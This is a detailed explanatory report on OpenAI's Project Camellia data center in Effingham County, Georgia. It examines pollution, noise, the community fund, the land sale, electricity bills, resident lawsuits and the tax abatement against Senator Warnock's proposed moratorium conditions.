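OpenAI's July list covers how much water the campus will use but not pollution. The main local question about air quality is what powers the campus when the grid fails.

Diesel generators are the industry's most common source of backup power, according to Ahmed Saeed, a computer scientist on the Georgia Tech panel. They emit exhaust and make noise, and do more of both if the operator also runs them outside emergencies. Callanan told the evening session that OpenAI plans to use battery storage instead of diesel generators on site. The panelists said they did not know what kind of backup the campus would have or how much. Menon doubted that batteries alone would be practical for a facility of hundreds of megawatts, because they suit short outages better than long ones.

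Her doubt is reasonable, because batteries would have to store 3.2 gigawatt-hours to run the full 3.2 GW for one hour and about 77 to run it for a day. But OpenAI may not need to keep everything running. Its agreement to let Georgia Power cut up to 1,000 megawatts suggests that it can shut down part of its computing for a while. Batteries could then power the rest during a short outage. Until OpenAI publishes a design, the best evidence that the site will have no diesel generators is Callanan's secondhand statement.

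Runoff is a more certain problem. Buildings, pavement and other hard surfaces would cover about 65% of the site, according to the regional review that the Effingham Herald described in August. Savannah Riverkeeper, an environmental group, warned that this could substantially increase stormwater and carry more pollutants into nearby waterways. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026) reported that residents in October were questioning a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands for the project, about 5% of the site. The county will review stormwater and wetlands rules later, when OpenAI submits its development plan. Good drainage could limit the damage, but it could hardly prevent all of it, which Warnock's condition requires if read literally.

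Pollution from power plants could also keep the campus from qualifying for the exemption. Georgia Power plans to build a natural gas turbine of about 800 megawatts at Plant McIntosh, also in Effingham County, and was waiting for state permits in late August. The turbine could supply roughly a quarter of the campus's demand, although its power would go into the shared grid. Warnock's office has not said whether the data center would "cause" emissions from such a plant. If so, no data center that relies on Georgia Power's gas plants could qualify.

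#### Noise and light

The July list includes no promise on noise or light, so most of what residents know about OpenAI's plans for either comes from Callanan. He said OpenAI would follow the county's buffer rules for heavy industry, build planted earth banks and do some things beyond what the county requires. Before construction, the company must submit a noise study that records existing sound levels and assesses the equipment OpenAI intends to install.

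A study does not limit how loud the campus may be. Laura Taylor, an economist who directs Georgia Tech's Energy Policy and Innovation Center, said her institution had reviewed 26 data center ordinances in Georgia. The most common limits at the property line were 65 decibels by day, about the level of a conversation, and 55 at night. Coweta County instead forbids a data center from adding more than five decibels to the existing level. The difference is large in the countryside. If the night-time level near a house is 40 decibels, the common rule would allow the noise to reach 55, which most people would hear as more than twice as loud, while Coweta's rule would limit it to 45.

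Ordinary noise limits may also miss the low-frequency hum that some data centers produce, which Taylor said can be harder to measure with traditional standards. The panelists described the hum's health effects as an emerging area of research.

Effingham officials had visited OpenAI's data center campus in Abilene, Texas, in the spring. "You didn't have to yell in order to hear each other," Callanan recalled. The visit is weak evidence of what neighbors will hear, because it lasted one working day and the building the delegation walked through was inactive. The Current GA first reported that OpenAI flew the delegation there. In August, citing a person familiar with the situation, it reported that the officials had paid for their own airfare and the IDA had covered the hotels. The outlet had requested expense records but had not received them by publication.

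Effingham County commissioner Roger Burdette, who had kept quiet about the deal to avoid scaring OpenAI away, called for a delay in the site plan vote on 3 November. He said he needed clearer assurances about noise and safety before he could support the plan, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). Richard Modliszewski, who represented OpenAI's affiliate, replied that the plan was preliminary and that the development plan would settle many engineering details, the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026) reported. Commissioners approved the site plan unanimously on 17 November, but OpenAI needs further approvals before construction, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026).

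Modliszewski's answer reflects how developers normally work, since engineers cannot predict noise precisely before they choose the equipment. It also means that the project received its first county approval with the ambiguity that Warnock wanted removed. OpenAI's July list is even vaguer about lighting. Other Georgia communities require operators to shield their lights and point them downward, and some measure the light at the property line at night, but the list sets no such standard.

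### The community fund

OpenAI first offered $20 million. It suddenly raised the offer to $80 million in the last days of the July negotiations, according to a person familiar with the talks who spoke to The Current GA. Aaron McLear, a vice president of communications at OpenAI, told the outlet that the company would provide the money even though the memorandum did not mention it. Buis wrote that OpenAI made the pledge after citizens asked for more information. That account does not match the dates, because the company announced the fund on the same day that most residents first heard of the project.

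On 1 September, four days after Warnock's call, the school district announced that OpenAI would spend $4.8 million on free breakfast and lunch for all of the district's more than 14,000 students in the 2026–27 school year. The grant was OpenAI's first large payment from the fund, and nothing shows that Warnock prompted it. Hank Evans, who leads community engagement for OpenAI, said that in weeks of meetings people had consistently asked the company to look after the county's children.

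Kim Dennis of the United Way estimated that the school meals could save a household more than $1,000 per child over the year, in a county where 11.3% of children lack reliable access to food. But the $4.8 million payment covers only one year. At that rate, the whole $80 million would pay for fewer than 17 years of meals, while Georgia Power's contract to supply the campus reportedly runs for 25 years. OpenAI has asked residents to rank parks and recreation projects and has invited nonprofits to apply for grants, but the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals* (2026) describes no board or vote through which residents would make the final choice.

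In October the company gave $2 million for trails at Atlas Park, a recreation area that the county plans to build near Highway 80. The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Gives $2 Million for Effingham County's Atlas Park* (2026) called the gift the latest investment tied to Project Camellia. The gift and the school meals total $6.8 million, or 8.5% of the fund, which is a fair start for a project not yet under construction. The money is not relevant to Warnock's conditions, though, because he did not ask developers for grants, and grants do not prevent a company from raising electric bills or polluting a creek.

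Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave an interview at the Mars Theatre in Springfield, the county seat, on 22 October. "Trust is earned over long periods of time," she said, and would depend on whether the company kept its commitments, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI CFO* (2026). About two weeks later, after the midterm elections, Friar said OpenAI would keep funding data centers despite opposition from voters (Landymore, *OpenAI Hears Voters’ Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers*, 2026).

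Her two remarks are compatible with each other but harder to reconcile with Lehane's. If OpenAI must earn the right to build, residents could in principle withhold it. Friar said trust would come slowly, as the company proved itself, but much of that proof could come only after the campus was running, and Warnock wanted guarantees before construction.

### The land purchase

In July, before Warnock called for a moratorium, OpenAI's affiliate Octans paid $773.6 million for about 1,440 acres in the industrial park, roughly $537,000 an acre, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026). IDA officials presented a figure of about $350 million when they discussed the sale in August, and the public did not learn the $773.6 million price until November.

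The lower figure was the share of the IDA, which owned the land and received about $346.5 million. Another $406 million went to Savannah Industrial Development LLC, a private company, or to others on its behalf. The two amounts leave about $21 million of the price unexplained. Herndon's August statement that the sale increased the authority's public funds by $350 million was accurate. But a resident could easily have mistaken that figure for the sale price, and would not have known from it that more than half of the money went to the private side of the deal.

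Such a split is not improper in itself. Herndon told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the project involved "privately controlled property," and a company with rights over land will expect payment for giving them up. But the land was publicly owned, and the price would have helped residents judge whether the IDA got a good deal. It is unclear whether Warnock's condition on NDAs would have forced anyone to publish the price.

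The IDA's share is large for a county of 75,000 people. The Current GA calculated in *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026) that $350 million would fund the whole county school system for more than a year. Herndon has proposed giving the county $90 million of it over three years to reduce property taxes, in addition to OpenAI's separate community fund.

Warnock left open whether his moratorium would cover Project Camellia, and the purchase also makes that question more important. If it did, OpenAI could not build until it met the conditions, after paying more than nine times its promised community fund for the site. The company would then have equally strong reasons to meet the conditions and to fight the moratorium in court.

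### Georgia Power's claim about bills

In WSB-TV's report on Warnock's visit, Georgia Power defended the project but did not address the moratorium. The utility said that OpenAI would pay for its own infrastructure and service, and that revenue from large customers would lower everyone's power bill. It made the same case when the contract took effect, two days before Warnock's call. Georgia Power estimates the savings from all its large customers at about $950 million a year from 2029. It raised its estimate of the typical family's savings from $102 to $180 a year.

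The claim holds when a new customer pays more than it costs to serve, because the surplus helps cover the plants and power lines that a utility has to pay for however much electricity it sells. In a hypothetical example, a data center pays $1.2 billion a year and adds $1 billion to the utility's costs, leaving other customers $200 million better off. If new plants cost more than planned and the added cost rises to $1.3 billion, while the data center's payments stay the same, other customers are $100 million worse off. Whether large customers lower bills therefore depends on how much they pay and how much they add to the utility's costs, and Georgia Power keeps both figures secret for OpenAI.

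Some evidence supports the company. It accepted a written commitment on household bills, and PSC staff did not object to its contract. Taylor, who does not work for either company, told the Effingham session that regular customers generally will not have to pay for infrastructure built specifically for large users. Her point supports the claim that data centers will not raise bills, but it does not establish that bills will fall.

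The counterargument is mostly about costs that can't be assigned to a single data center. Josh Tolbert, a candidate for the PSC, told Buis that the commission must make sure "indirect costs" do not reach ratepayers. For example, more demand for natural gas could raise fuel costs for every gas plant on the system. The scale of the expansion makes such effects harder to forecast. Taylor said that Georgia Power has announced contracts with 32 large customers that will need a total of more than 15 gigawatts by 2031 and 2032, well above the roughly 9.9 gigawatts of new capacity it had sought from the PSC. Georgia Power's spokesman, Joshua Peacock, said the company has enough capacity for OpenAI and the other large customers it expects, and can also import power from Alabama and Mississippi at peak times. It may still need more plants, and their cost is not yet known.

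Kim Greene, Georgia Power's chief executive, said in August that growth was pushing up electric rates in many parts of the country and that this "is not happening in Georgia." She was describing the present, when OpenAI draws no power. The savings she promised start in 2029 and apply only to base rates. The available evidence makes it plausible that large customers will keep base rates lower than they would otherwise have been. Georgia Power has not shown that the result will be "a lower power bill for everyone," which is a broader claim.

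### Business and policy groups

In a joint response to Warnock, the Effingham Chamber of Commerce and the IDA thanked him for his concern and agreed that people should ask hard questions, but said the county "cannot afford to lose sight of the opportunity in front of us," according to WSB-TV. The part of the response that WSB-TV broadcast did not include a position on a moratorium.

Neither the IDA nor the Chamber is a neutral judge of the project. The IDA negotiated the deal, and it emailed notice of the July vote to seven people, including the Chamber's past and current heads. The Chamber did organize the Georgia Tech sessions on 26 August, where residents could ask hard questions of people with no stake in the outcome, though OpenAI sent no one. The sessions came five weeks after the IDA approved the deal, and Warnock's complaint was largely about that order of events.

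Herndon, replying separately by email to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, said the IDA had to balance transparency against the confidentiality it needs to compete for projects. Counties do compete for large employers, and one that announced every inquiry might lose some of them. But his argument better explains secrecy in the early months than a vote the public had almost no chance to attend, since the company had already chosen its site by then.

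The Georgia Chamber of Commerce, the statewide business lobby, took a position close to Governor Kemp's. Its president, Chris Clark, told WSB-TV that the Chamber was "not saying every community needs a data center" but that "for some communities, it's a good fit." A statewide halt would stop communities from choosing for themselves, at least on projects that failed Warnock's conditions. Clark did not say how a community should decide, or what should happen when officials and residents disagree.

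J. Thomas Perdue of the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, a free-market research group, came closest to Warnock on openness. He told Buis that data centers are necessary but need to be transparent about their effects on the community, and he urged people not to "fall for common misconceptions." Residents who cannot see a contract or a water estimate, however, have little to go on except rumor. Burdette and Eric Johnson of the IDA had both complained of misinformation about a project whose details officials had kept from the public.

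The Data Center Coalition, the industry's national trade association, does not appear to have replied to Warnock as of 5 December 2026. Its president, Josh Levi, had opposed bills in the Georgia legislature to restrict data centers months earlier. In *Georgia risks competitive advantage with bills that curb data center growth*, Levi (2026) wrote that changing the rules after businesses have committed billions of dollars signals "regulatory volatility" to every industry. This argument is fairly strong for Project Camellia, since OpenAI had bought the land and signed a power contract by the time Warnock spoke. It is much weaker for developers who have yet to choose a site, because they would know the conditions in advance.

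News From The States reported in July that Levi was also linked to a group planning to promote data centers in Georgia. He did not discuss its plans in his statement to the outlet, and it was unclear how extensive the group's campaign would be.

Building trades unions have an interest in the outcome because OpenAI says the project will create thousands of construction and permanent jobs. Other developers would face the same conditions as OpenAI. The reports of Warnock's call by WSB-TV, Buis and The Current GA (*Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia*, 2026) mention no unions or other developers.

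## Effingham residents and their lawsuits

Organized opposition to Project Camellia centers on the Protect Effingham Alliance, the local nonprofit whose members met Warnock in Guyton. One of the group's leaders, John Smith, lives across the street from the site, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center*. Other residents have protested, signed a petition, written to a federal agency and gone to court. It is unclear how large the Alliance is or how much of this it organized.

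### Before Warnock's visit

OpenAI held an open house in Rincon on 23 July, the day after announcing the project. Nearly 1,000 people attended, and about 300 others protested outside. The Current (2026) described opponents ranging from "79-year-old Baptists to blue-haired liberal high school students." By that evening, a petition to cancel the project had more than 7,000 signatures. That would be nearly a tenth of the county's population if every signer lived there, but some opponents came from outside the county. Bill Wright, a Savannah resident, had left Northern Virginia to get away from data centers. He said that developers "make promises with no guarantees," a complaint much like the one Warnock made five weeks later.

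Many residents were as angry about the secrecy as about the campus. Larry Holloway, a 79-year-old retired paper mill worker, said, "That's not how democracy is supposed to work." He and another opponent, Scott Gordy, questioned Roger Burdette, their county commissioner, for about 15 minutes, according to The Current's *2 Effingham voters quiz their commissioner* (2026). Burdette said, "You should trust us on this," and told residents that he had been skeptical of data centers until he visited OpenAI's campus in Texas.

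Burdette also said officials had been silent because OpenAI had not sent the county a written proposal until very recently (The Current, *As Effingham County data center plan advances next step is state evaluation*, 2026). That might explain why they had few details to publish, but they could still have told residents that talks were under way. Aaron McLear of OpenAI called the project "a done deal" that evening, although the county had not yet approved a site plan.

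#### The civil rights complaint

On 27 July, someone in Guyton emailed the *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2026) to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Title VI forbids recipients of federal money to discriminate by race, color or national origin, and the complaint lists the county commission, the school district and regional and state planning bodies as recipients. The EPA redacted the sender's name from the released copy, which does not mention the Alliance.

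The complainant argued that the county had placed the campus beside people who could not afford to move away. The site is less than a quarter-mile from homes and less than half a mile from Blandford Elementary School, where 51% of students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Many nearby families had moved there because they could not afford to buy homes in Savannah. The complainant also accused officials of spending five years widening roads and laying sewers for industry while telling residents the work was for new housing.

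The complaint faces a legal difficulty because Title VI does not cover income, and the complainant described a working-class neighborhood but gave no figures on race or national origin. One feared harm was exhaust from diesel generators, but the county manager later said that OpenAI plans to use batteries.

The complainant had asked for a moratorium a month before Warnock did, requesting that the EPA work with a state agency to halt permits and zoning for Project Camellia until a full federal environmental study was complete. The complainant also wanted the county to consider other sites among its 8,500 acres of industrial land. Even a successful Title VI case might not stop construction, since the law's main sanction is the loss of federal funds. As of 5 December 2026, the EPA does not appear to have responded publicly.

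### How residents received Warnock

Smith thanked Warnock on 28 August for coming to a county that often votes Republican. He said residents expect elected representatives to look after their interests "even if we didn't necessarily vote for them." Isaiah Scott, a conservationist who also stood with Warnock outside the church, told reporters, "This has been the most united I've seen the Effingham community." He thought it unfortunate that a data center had been the cause, but was proud to see people speaking up.

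In the remarks Jones reported, both men welcomed the attention and the chance to be heard, but neither endorsed a statewide moratorium. Carrie Weber, another resident in the photograph with Warnock, spoke at length to the county commissioners the next day but does not appear to have commented publicly on his proposal.

Warnock had met a handful of people who were already concerned about the project, so their welcome is weak evidence of how Republican voters generally saw him. The July protest is somewhat better evidence that the issue crossed party lines. A construction worker who had lived in the county for seven years told The Current at the protest that he would vote for a Democrat for the first time. But he was complaining about the county commissioners, and Warnock had not yet become involved.

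### The workshop of 29 August

The county commission held a public workshop in Springfield on the Saturday morning after Warnock's visit. It was the commissioners' first work session devoted to hearing from residents since the July announcement. The county had advertised the session's hours, so it was probably not a response to Warnock.

Protesters stood outside in a drizzle. The Effingham Herald counted about 75 people in the chamber and 25 in an overflow room. The Current (2026) reported about 70 in the chamber and about a dozen in the overflow room, with more than 100 others watching online at times. OpenAI sent nobody, and the commission's chairman, Damon Rahn, was absent.

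County Manager Tim Callanan opened the meeting with an 80-to-90-minute presentation. He covered the history of the IDA, stressing its independence from the elected commission, then OpenAI's plans for water, electricity and noise. About halfway through, a resident named Al Levey shouted, "You're doing this to limit our questions," and the crowd applauded. Some people later praised the presentation. When Callanan finished, commissioners let close to 20 residents speak, did not enforce the three-minute limit and stayed about an hour and a half past the scheduled end.

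#### Noise

Raymond Carver, who lives near the site, spoke first. He said his family had bought their home for the quiet, and he doubted that planted vegetation would block enough noise. He also asked about heat from the campus, which he wanted moved away from homes and schools.

Other residents raised concerns about low-frequency hum, which ordinary noise limits can miss. Some also worried about electromagnetic radiation, a weaker concern because the fields around electrical equipment fade quickly with distance.

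#### Hurricanes and batteries

Weber said that rural residents already go without power for eight to 14 days after a hurricane. She was "terrified" that the outages would get longer if Georgia Power restored the data center's supply before theirs. OpenAI's agreement to accept cuts when the grid is strained does not settle her concern about which lines crews repair first, because outages after a hurricane usually come from broken lines.

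Residents also began to worry about fires because OpenAI reportedly plans to use batteries for backup power. Callanan replied that the company had discussed giving local emergency crews extra equipment and training, because battery fires have to be fought differently. Burdette promised to look further into the risk.

#### Groundwater

Kenny Lak, a Rincon attorney, objected to putting large batteries over permeable soil in an aquifer recharge area, where water soaks into the ground and replenishes the aquifer. He also said the county's filing for the Development of Regional Impact (DRI) review, a regional study of a large project's effects that comes before the local decision, lacked important information on the environment, water systems and waste. The water and energy fields on the county's July form were blank, which partly supports his criticism.

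Lak gave commissioners a large packet of research and told them they could still refuse the site plan. Refusing it on the grounds he gave would have been difficult because that review concerns layout. Unless they found a layout rule that the plan broke, commissioners would have risked a lawsuit from OpenAI.

#### Bills

Nancy Walmsley asked whether the campus would increase demand for natural gas as well as electricity, raising household bills for both. She expected OpenAI's promises to "fall flat." Burdette said the gas question concerned him too.

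She had asked about something the assurances to residents left out, since OpenAI's July promise about their rates covers electricity but not gas.

Residents also wanted information from neutral sources, and contracts instead of promises. That is close to Warnock's demand for guarantees, though many residents had been making the same complaint since July.

#### Smith's call for a county moratorium

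Smith gave the clearest direct response to Warnock of any resident. He demanded that the county halt data centers for 18 months while it reviewed its policies, and said, "I will echo Senator Warnock's statement. This is Effingham County, not OpenAI County."

Smith's proposal differed from Warnock's in that it had an end date, it covered one county, and Smith did not mention exemptions for developers who met conditions. It would have lasted more than three times as long as Savannah's 155-day moratorium. Smith conceded that it would not stop OpenAI. "I know it won't impact Project Camellia, but we need this protection," he said, adding that the county had needed it six months earlier.

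The concession separates the Alliance's immediate demand from the hopes of residents who wanted the campus canceled.

### What the commissioners conceded

Burdette, whose district includes the site, answered most of the questions. Five weeks after asking residents to trust him, he told them, "Part of transparency is admitting when you're wrong, and I was wrong." He said he should have made the project public, but he did not withdraw his support for the data center. He was up for reelection in November, which gave him a reason to make peace with his constituents.

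Commissioner Beth Helmly said the county should consider a moratorium on future data centers so it could write stronger ordinances. She wanted to make data centers a conditional use, meaning the county would review each one separately and could attach requirements. Burdette agreed. Neither measure was meant for Project Camellia.

Helmly told residents about OpenAI's campus that the county needed to "push back" and "get everything in writing," and she saw no deadline that would prevent this. The commission approved the site plan less than 12 weeks later. Helmly also suggested that the county might ask the General Assembly to change how development authorities work, because only the legislature can alter the IDA's independence. Such a change would address the lack of public control that Warnock had criticized, but like his own proposal, it would require state lawmakers to act.

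### Residents who favor the project

Few residents have spoken publicly in favor of the data center. At the July open house, dozens of people talked to OpenAI staff about jobs, of which the company was promising at least 400, though wanting a job there is not quite the same as supporting the project. The Current found that almost everyone at the workshop was opposed.

Public meetings probably understate support for the project, because someone who expects a job or a lower tax bill has less reason to spend a Saturday at one than someone who expects to hear the fans at home. But the promise of money did not persuade everyone. Weber interrupted a discussion of the project's benefits to say, "We would rather pay taxes than sell our souls."

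### The lawsuits

Opponents filed at least three lawsuits over Project Camellia between 2 September and 6 November 2026. All three challenge decisions that officials made before Warnock's August call, and there is no evidence that he prompted them. As of 11 November 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on any of the claims.

#### The zoning ordinance

Carver, Michelle Finch-Mincey and Lehman Mincey Jr. sued the county in Effingham County Superior Court on 2 September. Carver had stood behind Warnock outside the church five days earlier. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026) says the suit challenges Ordinance 2026-352, which commissioners approved on 4 August, about two weeks after OpenAI announced the project.

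The ordinance matters because industrial zoning does not permit every industrial building. Lee (2026), in *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*, explained that the county's code lets owners of industrial land build some things, such as warehouses, automatically, and others, such as container storage yards, only under case-by-case conditions. The ordinance allowed data centers without conditions. The plaintiffs' case suggests that the zoning did not fully allow the project until August, although OpenAI and the county had described the land as already zoned for it.

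The plaintiffs argue that county rules required a public hearing before the Planning Board and another before the commission, and that officials held neither. They also cite Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law, which requires a hearing before certain zoning decisions. They want the judge to throw out the ordinance and bar the county from using it unless officials follow the required steps. They have not asked the court to halt the campus. Greg Gilluly, one of their lawyers, said the suit attacks the process because "the people deserve transparency in their government actions." The county told Lee that it does not comment on litigation.

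This looks like the simplest of the three cases to prove, since official records should show whether the hearings took place. Winning might not change much, because the county could hold the hearings and pass the same ordinance again. Until then, OpenAI's zoning permission would be in doubt, and the site plan approval that followed might be too. Residents would also get the public hearing whose absence Warnock had criticized.

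The plaintiffs added wider allegations, including conflicts of interest and an improperly announced closed session. They say Callanan signed an NDA with OpenAI. If so, the secrecy agreements covered the county's own administration as well as the IDA. The plaintiffs have not yet proved any of this in court.

#### The land deal

On 21 September, opponents sued the IDA, alleging it violated Georgia's open-government laws, according to the Effingham Herald's *Second Lawsuit Targets Effingham IDA Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026). Lee's *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center* (2026) reported that they asked a judge to void key parts of the deal. Krugman's *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026) described the people challenging the project as residents and environmental advocates.

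Lee's report links the case to the Southern Environmental Law Center and One Hundred Miles, the coastal group that had objected to the secrecy of Georgia Power's contract. The law center usually represents other groups, so One Hundred Miles is probably a plaintiff and the center its counsel.

In late October the plaintiffs asked the judge to void the land deal without a trial. They accuse the IDA of breaking open-meetings and public-records laws, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026). A judge can generally rule without a trial only if the two sides do not dispute the important facts.

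The way the IDA announced its vote on 21 July favors the plaintiffs. The Current GA reported that the IDA had not posted notice on its website, as the Open Meetings Act requires. The IDA did email the editor of the Effingham Herald, which runs the county's legal notices, but the weekly paper's next issue was not due until the day after the vote. Brandt Herndon maintains that the IDA's meetings are legal and has pointed out that few people attend any of them.

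In its defense, the IDA could argue that the July vote took place at a special meeting, which generally needs less notice than a regular one. It could also argue that a defect in that meeting does not undo the land sale, because the board was voting on the memorandum about investment and taxes, and the land agreement had moved forward in March.

A contract signed by an earlier IDA board complicates the question of who had to approve the sale. It made Broe Real Estate and OmniTRAX the exclusive agent and master developer for nearly 2,600 acres of the authority's land, including OpenAI's site. According to the Effingham Herald, Broe could sign agreements for the authority out of public view. The IDA may argue that this shows the sale followed its normal process. The plaintiffs could reply that a public body should not be able to avoid open-government laws by having a private company sign for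 it.

This suit threatens the campus most directly. OpenAI's affiliate paid $773.6 million for the land, and a judge who voided the sale would have to decide who returns the money. The IDA might be able to approve the sale again in public, but residents and OpenAI could then press for different terms.

#### The racketeering claim

Carver, Finch-Mincey and Mincey filed another suit on 6 November, this time in Effingham State Court. WSB-TV's *OpenAI accused of racketeering, conspiracy over Georgia data center plan* (2026) lists OpenAI, the IDA and county officials among the defendants. This appears to be the first of the three suits to name OpenAI as a defendant. WSB-TV called it the second lawsuit against the company, but Lee had reported that the county was the only defendant in the zoning suit.

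The plaintiffs allege fraud and civil racketeering and seek damages, according to the Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* (2026). Legislators wrote racketeering laws mainly to fight organized crime, but private citizens can also sue under them over losses caused by a pattern of certain crimes. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the defendants worked together to hide the project and its terms "until the land was committed."

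Secrecy alone would not prove racketeering. The plaintiffs could point to the April town hall, where Herndon reportedly denied that the IDA was actively considering a data center. Even if a jury found that denial deliberately false, the plaintiffs would probably still have to show that it was part of a wider pattern and that it cost them money.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Georgia county leaders hit with Mafia-style RICO racketeering lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs say the project has already reduced their property values. OpenAI has not built the campus, so any loss so far would have to come from buyers' expectations of it. Damages would compensate the three plaintiffs for that loss but would not stop construction.

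## Effingham County's decisions and moratoria elsewhere in Georgia

Brandt Herndon, the IDA's chief executive, defended the deal against Warnock's charge of secrecy. In the statement he emailed to Swartz, Herndon said Project Camellia came from a process involving "privately controlled property, negotiations and multiple parties." He also argued that the IDA needs confidentiality to compete for employers. County leaders did not respond when WSB-TV asked them about the project and the complaints of secrecy.

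Herndon had a point about the other parties, since it was not the IDA's place to publish OpenAI's talks over electricity and land. But the tax terms were different because, as The Current GA explained, Georgia agencies may negotiate in private but any approval of a deal that affects public revenue must be public. On 20 July, the day before the IDA voted, county officials told the Effingham Herald that a deal was ready and demanded that the paper hold the news until the day after the meeting. Effingham was no longer competing with anyone for the campus by then, so Herndon's argument does not explain the embargo.

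County chairman Damon Rahn had answered similar accusations in early August, about three weeks before Warnock's visit. "Any elected official within this panel here has signed zero NDAs," he said, according to the Effingham Herald's *Project Camellia*. He added that the county had no agreements with OpenAI. Both statements can be true without addressing Warnock's accusations. Herndon, who did sign an NDA, and county manager Tim Callanan are not elected officials. Residents have accused Callanan in court of signing an NDA as well. The IDA held the agreement with OpenAI.

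Rahn also told residents that commissioners could not remove the IDA's board members over "policy disputes or disagreements." The county's five commission districts and the cities of Rincon, Springfield and Guyton appoint board members to four-year terms. Voters angry about the deal could vote against the officials who choose the board, but they could not quickly change the board. That weakens Governor Kemp's argument that local people make these decisions.

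Two members of the county's Planning Board, Neal Kessler and Lyndsay Smith, also raised concerns about communication and what the board knew of the project, then resigned over the summer, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Planning Board Resignations Raise Data Center Questions* (2026).

### The tax deal

County officials argue mainly that Project Camellia will lower residents' taxes. They have also cited economic diversification and less traffic. Warnock's second condition bars "sweetheart tax giveaways to developers," so the deal's value to OpenAI matters as much as its value to the county.

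#### What OpenAI will pay

For 15 years, OpenAI will pay an agreed sum, called a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), instead of ordinary property tax on its buildings and equipment. Development authorities in Georgia usually arrange this by holding legal title to the property, which takes it off the tax rolls, and leasing it to the company.

Local tax rates are in mills. One mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of assessed value, and Georgia assesses property at 40% of its market value. For each $1 billion of buildings and equipment, the calculation works roughly like this:

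1. The assessed value is 40% of $1 billion, or $400 million.
2. At 32 mills, the rate in the deal, the full tax would be $12.8 million a year.
3. The 50% abatement reduces the payment to $6.4 million.

If the whole campus were worth $20 billion, OpenAI would pay $128 million a year. The IDA's estimate of about $870 million over 15 years averages $58 million a year, probably because the memorandum spreads the investment from 2028 to 2034 and computers lose value quickly. The county will reassess the campus as OpenAI builds it. The company may hire its own appraiser, subject to the county's approval, so a dispute over the value of used computer chips could change the payments by millions of dollars.

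The IDA changed OpenAI's PILOT rate on 31 August, three days after Warnock's call. The original memorandum tied the PILOT to the 2026 tax rates, which local governments were about to cut for residents. Without a change, OpenAI would have benefited from those cuts for 15 years. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026) reported that the amendment instead fixed the rate at 32 mills. This protects the county if tax rates fall further, but OpenAI gains if they rise above 32 mills. Lawyers were reviewing the documents in the days before the vote, and nothing links the change to Warnock.

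Land is outside the abatement. OpenAI's payments on it begin on 1 January 2027, before the PILOT starts, and depend on its assessed value.

The structure also lets Effingham's school district keep a state grant for districts whose tax base is small relative to their enrollment. Because the campus will not appear on the county's list of taxable property, the district can receive the grant while also collecting money from OpenAI. According to The Current GA, this helped persuade the school superintendent, Yancy Ford, who had been skeptical of the project. The arrangement is less attractive for taxpayers in the rest of Georgia, who will keep funding the grant despite the $20 billion campus.

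#### What a homeowner saves

The first tax cuts depend on what the Industrial Development Authority (IDA) makes from selling the land, because OpenAI has not built anything that would generate payments in lieu of taxes. On 31 August the IDA's board approved an agreement to give the county $21 million and the schools $9 million in the agreement's first 30 days. The transfers can total up to $90 million over three years.

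The agreement describes the money as funding for economic development, including roads, water and sewer lines, and affordable housing. Chris Murphy, the IDA's attorney, said this wording gave the authority a legal basis for its contributions. In practice, the money helps the county and schools pay for their work while charging residents less.

The school board voted the same morning to cut its rate from the previous year's 18.45 mills to 16.45. The IDA also asked the county not to collect the authority's own two-mill tax in 2026. County commissioners still had to approve the school rate, and the county and school boards had yet to consider the IDA's measures.

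If all the proposed cuts took effect, the owner of a $250,000 house with an assessed value of $100,000 and no exemptions would save $400 a year. The school tax on the house would fall from $1,845 to $1,645, and the $200 tax for the IDA would be eliminated.

At 32 mills, the owner would owe $3,200, so the $400 saving is 12.5% of the bill, well short of the 40% cut that the county estimates for the average homeowner. The county could add to the savings by cutting its own rate. The school district equates $9 million with two mills, so the county's $21 million might replace about 4.7 mills, saving this owner another $470. Together, the savings would be about 27% of the bill, and the rest of the 40% would have to come from other tax relief or other funds.

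How long the savings will last is also uncertain. The IDA must vote on its tax waiver every year, and its agreement with the county and schools lasts three years. The five phases of investment in OpenAI's memorandum run until 2034, so the PILOT may still be small when the transfers end. The county's longer-term plan, Project Zero, would eliminate property taxes on owner-occupied homes, and The Current GA (2026) reported that revenue from the campus could help fund it. If OpenAI built more slowly than planned, the county would have to find other revenue or raise taxes again.

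Several residents tried to speak at the IDA's meeting, but officials told them that the rules for a special called meeting did not allow it. Raymond Carver, who had stood with Warnock in Guyton, said neighbors felt they were "being monetized." The IDA had now approved two major parts of the deal at meetings where no resident spoke. The second approval came three days after Warnock criticized the IDA for the first.

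#### Could the deal pass Warnock's condition?

Senator Warnock's office has not defined "sweetheart giveaway." If the term covers only deals in which the public loses money, the county can reasonably argue that its deal does not qualify. OpenAI would become Effingham's largest taxpayer even if it paid half the usual tax. The land would bring in far less tax revenue without a data center, and the amended rate prevents the company from benefiting from residents' tax cuts.

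That case assumes that OpenAI would have gone elsewhere without the abatement, which nobody outside the company knows. The site had features that OpenAI could not easily find in another county, including 1,400 acres in an industrial park and a utility willing to supply 3.2 GW. University of Georgia auditors had doubted that most data centers needed a different incentive, the state sales tax exemption.

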